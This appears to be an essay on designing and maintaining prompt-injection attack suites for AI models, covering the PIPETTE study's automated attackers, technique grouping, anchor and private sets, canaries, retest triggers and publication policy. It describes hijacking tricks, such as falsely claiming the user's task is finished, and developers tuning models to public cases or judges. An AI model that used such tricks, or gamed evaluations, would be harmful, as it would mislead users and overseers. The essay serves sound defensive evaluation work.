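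A suite can grow without becoming a better test. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on a study in which the larger collection of attacks was less useful.

*PIPETTE* used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to try to hijack a small Qwen model on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and broke 68.75% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33.39%. It then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's collection and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

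*PIPETTE* attributes this to the attackers reusing a few tricks. For example, once an attacker discovers that claiming the user's task is already finished works, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that claim. Both attackers had a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measured differences in wording. The model would have learned to resist thousands of versions of the same few tricks.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but the test had only 40 tasks. In the main comparison, 19 tasks were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours the larger collection. Applying the result to test suites is also an inference, because the study was about training data.

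Suppose a suite has 100 attacks, of which 60 are rewordings of one trick and the other 40 each use a different trick. All 100 succeed against the old target. If the developer fixes only the reworded trick, the attack success rate (ASR) drops from 100% to 40%. If each trick is counted once, the ASR drops only to 98%, because 40 of the 41 tricks still work.

Counting a case as broken if any attack works avoids this distortion, but the suite still looks more thorough than it is. Removing exact copies isn't enough. Dziemian and colleagues did so and still found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These were a small share of the successful attacks, so they probably had little effect on the overall results.

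Testers can instead group attacks by technique. In *PIPETTE*, a language model describes how each attack works, an algorithm reduces the descriptions to a set of basic techniques, and a grader rates how well the known techniques explain a new attack. A suite's maintainers could use a similar method and give each group equal weight. They should keep some of the rewordings, because these show whether a defence recognises the technique or only its usual wording. The grouping depends on a model's judgement, so people should check a sample.

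### A procedure

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, which updates its basket of goods as people's purchases change. It suggests keeping some tasks stable for comparison over time and adding a changing set of recent ones. That paper is about agents that do security work, but the idea suits attack suites too. Adding a private set gives three parts:

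| Part | What changes between versions | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | Nothing | Comparing targets over several years and noticing when an old weakness returns |
| Refreshed set | New attacks and stronger attackers come in | Estimating robustness to current attackers |
| Private set | New cases replace any that may have leaked | Checking whether developers have trained on the public cases |

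The private set works best if the tester splits each new batch of cases at random, publishing half and keeping the other half private. The halves should then be about equally hard. If a later target has an ASR of 4% on the public half and 15% on the private half, its developer has probably trained on the public cases or on something very similar.

An adaptive attack is a procedure, so each version of every set should include the search program, the attacker model and the budget as well as any stored text. The tester should run a new search on each target. For the anchor set, an attacker model with public weights is the safest choice because no provider can change or withdraw it.

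When a new version of the suite comes out, the tester runs it on the current target and at least one older target. Statistical agencies similarly price both the old and new baskets for the same period when they change the basket of a price index. The tester also runs the anchor set on these targets. If an unchanged target's score on the anchor set moves by more than chance would explain, some part of the test has probably changed, such as the judge or the software.

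Versioning and re-running an attack suite requires a record of every setting. For the target, that means the exact model, system prompt, filters and reasoning effort. For the attack, it means the code, the attacker model, the number of attempts and the feedback the attacker received. The record should also include the cases, the judge and its instructions, the software versions, the dates and every response. MLCommons keeps most of this for v1.0. It accidentally used one Qwen model on both sides, which shows why the record should identify models by their weights. Any change to the attacks, cases, number of attempts or judge should create a new version, even if it only fixes a bug.

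The suite should also include harmless control cases. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a language model for cybersecurity, tested that model with attacks from Gray Swan's competition and with harmless text. In one harmless scenario, the checker still recorded the action it was built to detect. Such controls show how often a target appears to fall for an attack when there was none.

### When to test again

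Some events should lead to a new test immediately:

- The provider changes the model, system prompt, filters or tools.
- Someone publishes an attack that works on a similar target, or releases a much stronger model with public weights that attackers could use.
- A user or researcher reports a successful attack on the product.
- The tester finds a fault in the judge or the test software.
- Nearly every target scores close to 0% or 100%, so the suite can't tell them apart.

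The first and third call for a test of the affected product. A new attack or attacker calls for tests of all similar products, including unchanged ones. If the judge is faulty, the tester can often just rescore the saved responses. The last calls for a new suite, since rerunning the old one would add little.

A score also needs an expiry date, because testers won't hear about every new attack. Three months seems reasonable for an agent that handles private data or money, because attackers have improved quickly and the competition's organisers chose the same interval. A year may be enough for a tool that can do little harm. After that date, the score is still a valid record of how the product did against the attackers of its time, but the developer should stop using it to describe the product's current robustness. A mathematical guarantee doesn't need an expiry date as long as the target and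 the threat model stay the same.

### Costs and withdrawn models

Replaying stored attacks takes fairly few runs. The competition's replays took about 39,000 runs across 15 models, compared with more than 270,000 attempts in the competition itself. Fresh searches take many more. With 100 cases and 200 attempts per case, one target needs up to 20,000 attempts, and adding ten old targets would bring the total to as many as 220,000. A tester with limited resources could replay stored attacks on all the old targets and run the full search only on the current target and one or two old ones.

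Some older target models won't be available for re-runs. MLCommons lost two of the ten models it had selected for v1.0 before testing finished, because the company hosting them changed its service. Providers also retire their own models, often while customers still cite the old scores.

A provider can partly solve this by running the newest suite on a model before withdrawing it, so that the model has a score on both versions. Testers can also run every version on a reference target with public weights. In the invented example, a reference with an ASR of 10% on v1 and 45% on v2 would show that v2 is much harder. Testers still couldn't infer the old assistant's 41% from these scores, because the new attacks may affect the two targets differently. Saved responses help if the judge changes, but they can't show how a withdrawn model would have responded to a new attack.

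### How much to publish

Publishing an attack lets other people repeat the test and find its mistakes. Fort found a bug in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", which would have been much harder if the attack had been secret.

Developers can train on published attacks, and criminals can use them. Maple and colleagues also worry that developers could tune a model to satisfy a published judge. MLCommons therefore publishes its method, scoring rules, judge error rates and overall results, but withholds the attacks, their code and the judge's instructions. Authorised auditors and researchers can ask to see the withheld material. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is a useful check, but open publication would allow much more scrutiny.

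Keeping attacks secret also limits which models a tester can use. Every test of a hosted model sends the attacks to its provider, who may keep them. This was one reason MLCommons tested only models with public weights in v1.0, which excluded the closed models that many people use. A tester who sends private cases to a provider should replace them regularly and, unless the provider has agreed not to keep them, count them as exposed. The tester can also put a random string, called a canary, in the private files. If a model later reproduces the string, those files have probably leaked into its training data.

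Gray Swan published its scenarios and judging system but only 95 of its attacks, all of which had worked on a Qwen model and failed on every closed model. Each participating developer gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and the British and American government institutes get all of them. Dziemian says that withholding the other attacks from developers will keep future tests reliable.

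The 95 public attacks are weak, which makes them safe to release but a poor test. *CT0* tested its model on them and found that it took the attacker's intended action in 14 of 89 cases, compared with 7 for an ordinary Qwen model. The paper warns that the attacks aren't a representative sample. An outside researcher can use them to find a very vulnerable model, but a perfect score is almost no evidence of how well a model would resist the attacks that Gray Swan kept back.

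A reasonable compromise is to publish attacks after a delay. The tester could share new attacks immediately with the developers who need to fix the weaknesses, and add them to the public set after they stop working on widely used products. The code for running and scoring the tests should be public from the start, except any part that would let developers tune their models to the judge. A delay gives less protection to models with public weights, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Some attacks on those models may have to stay private permanently.
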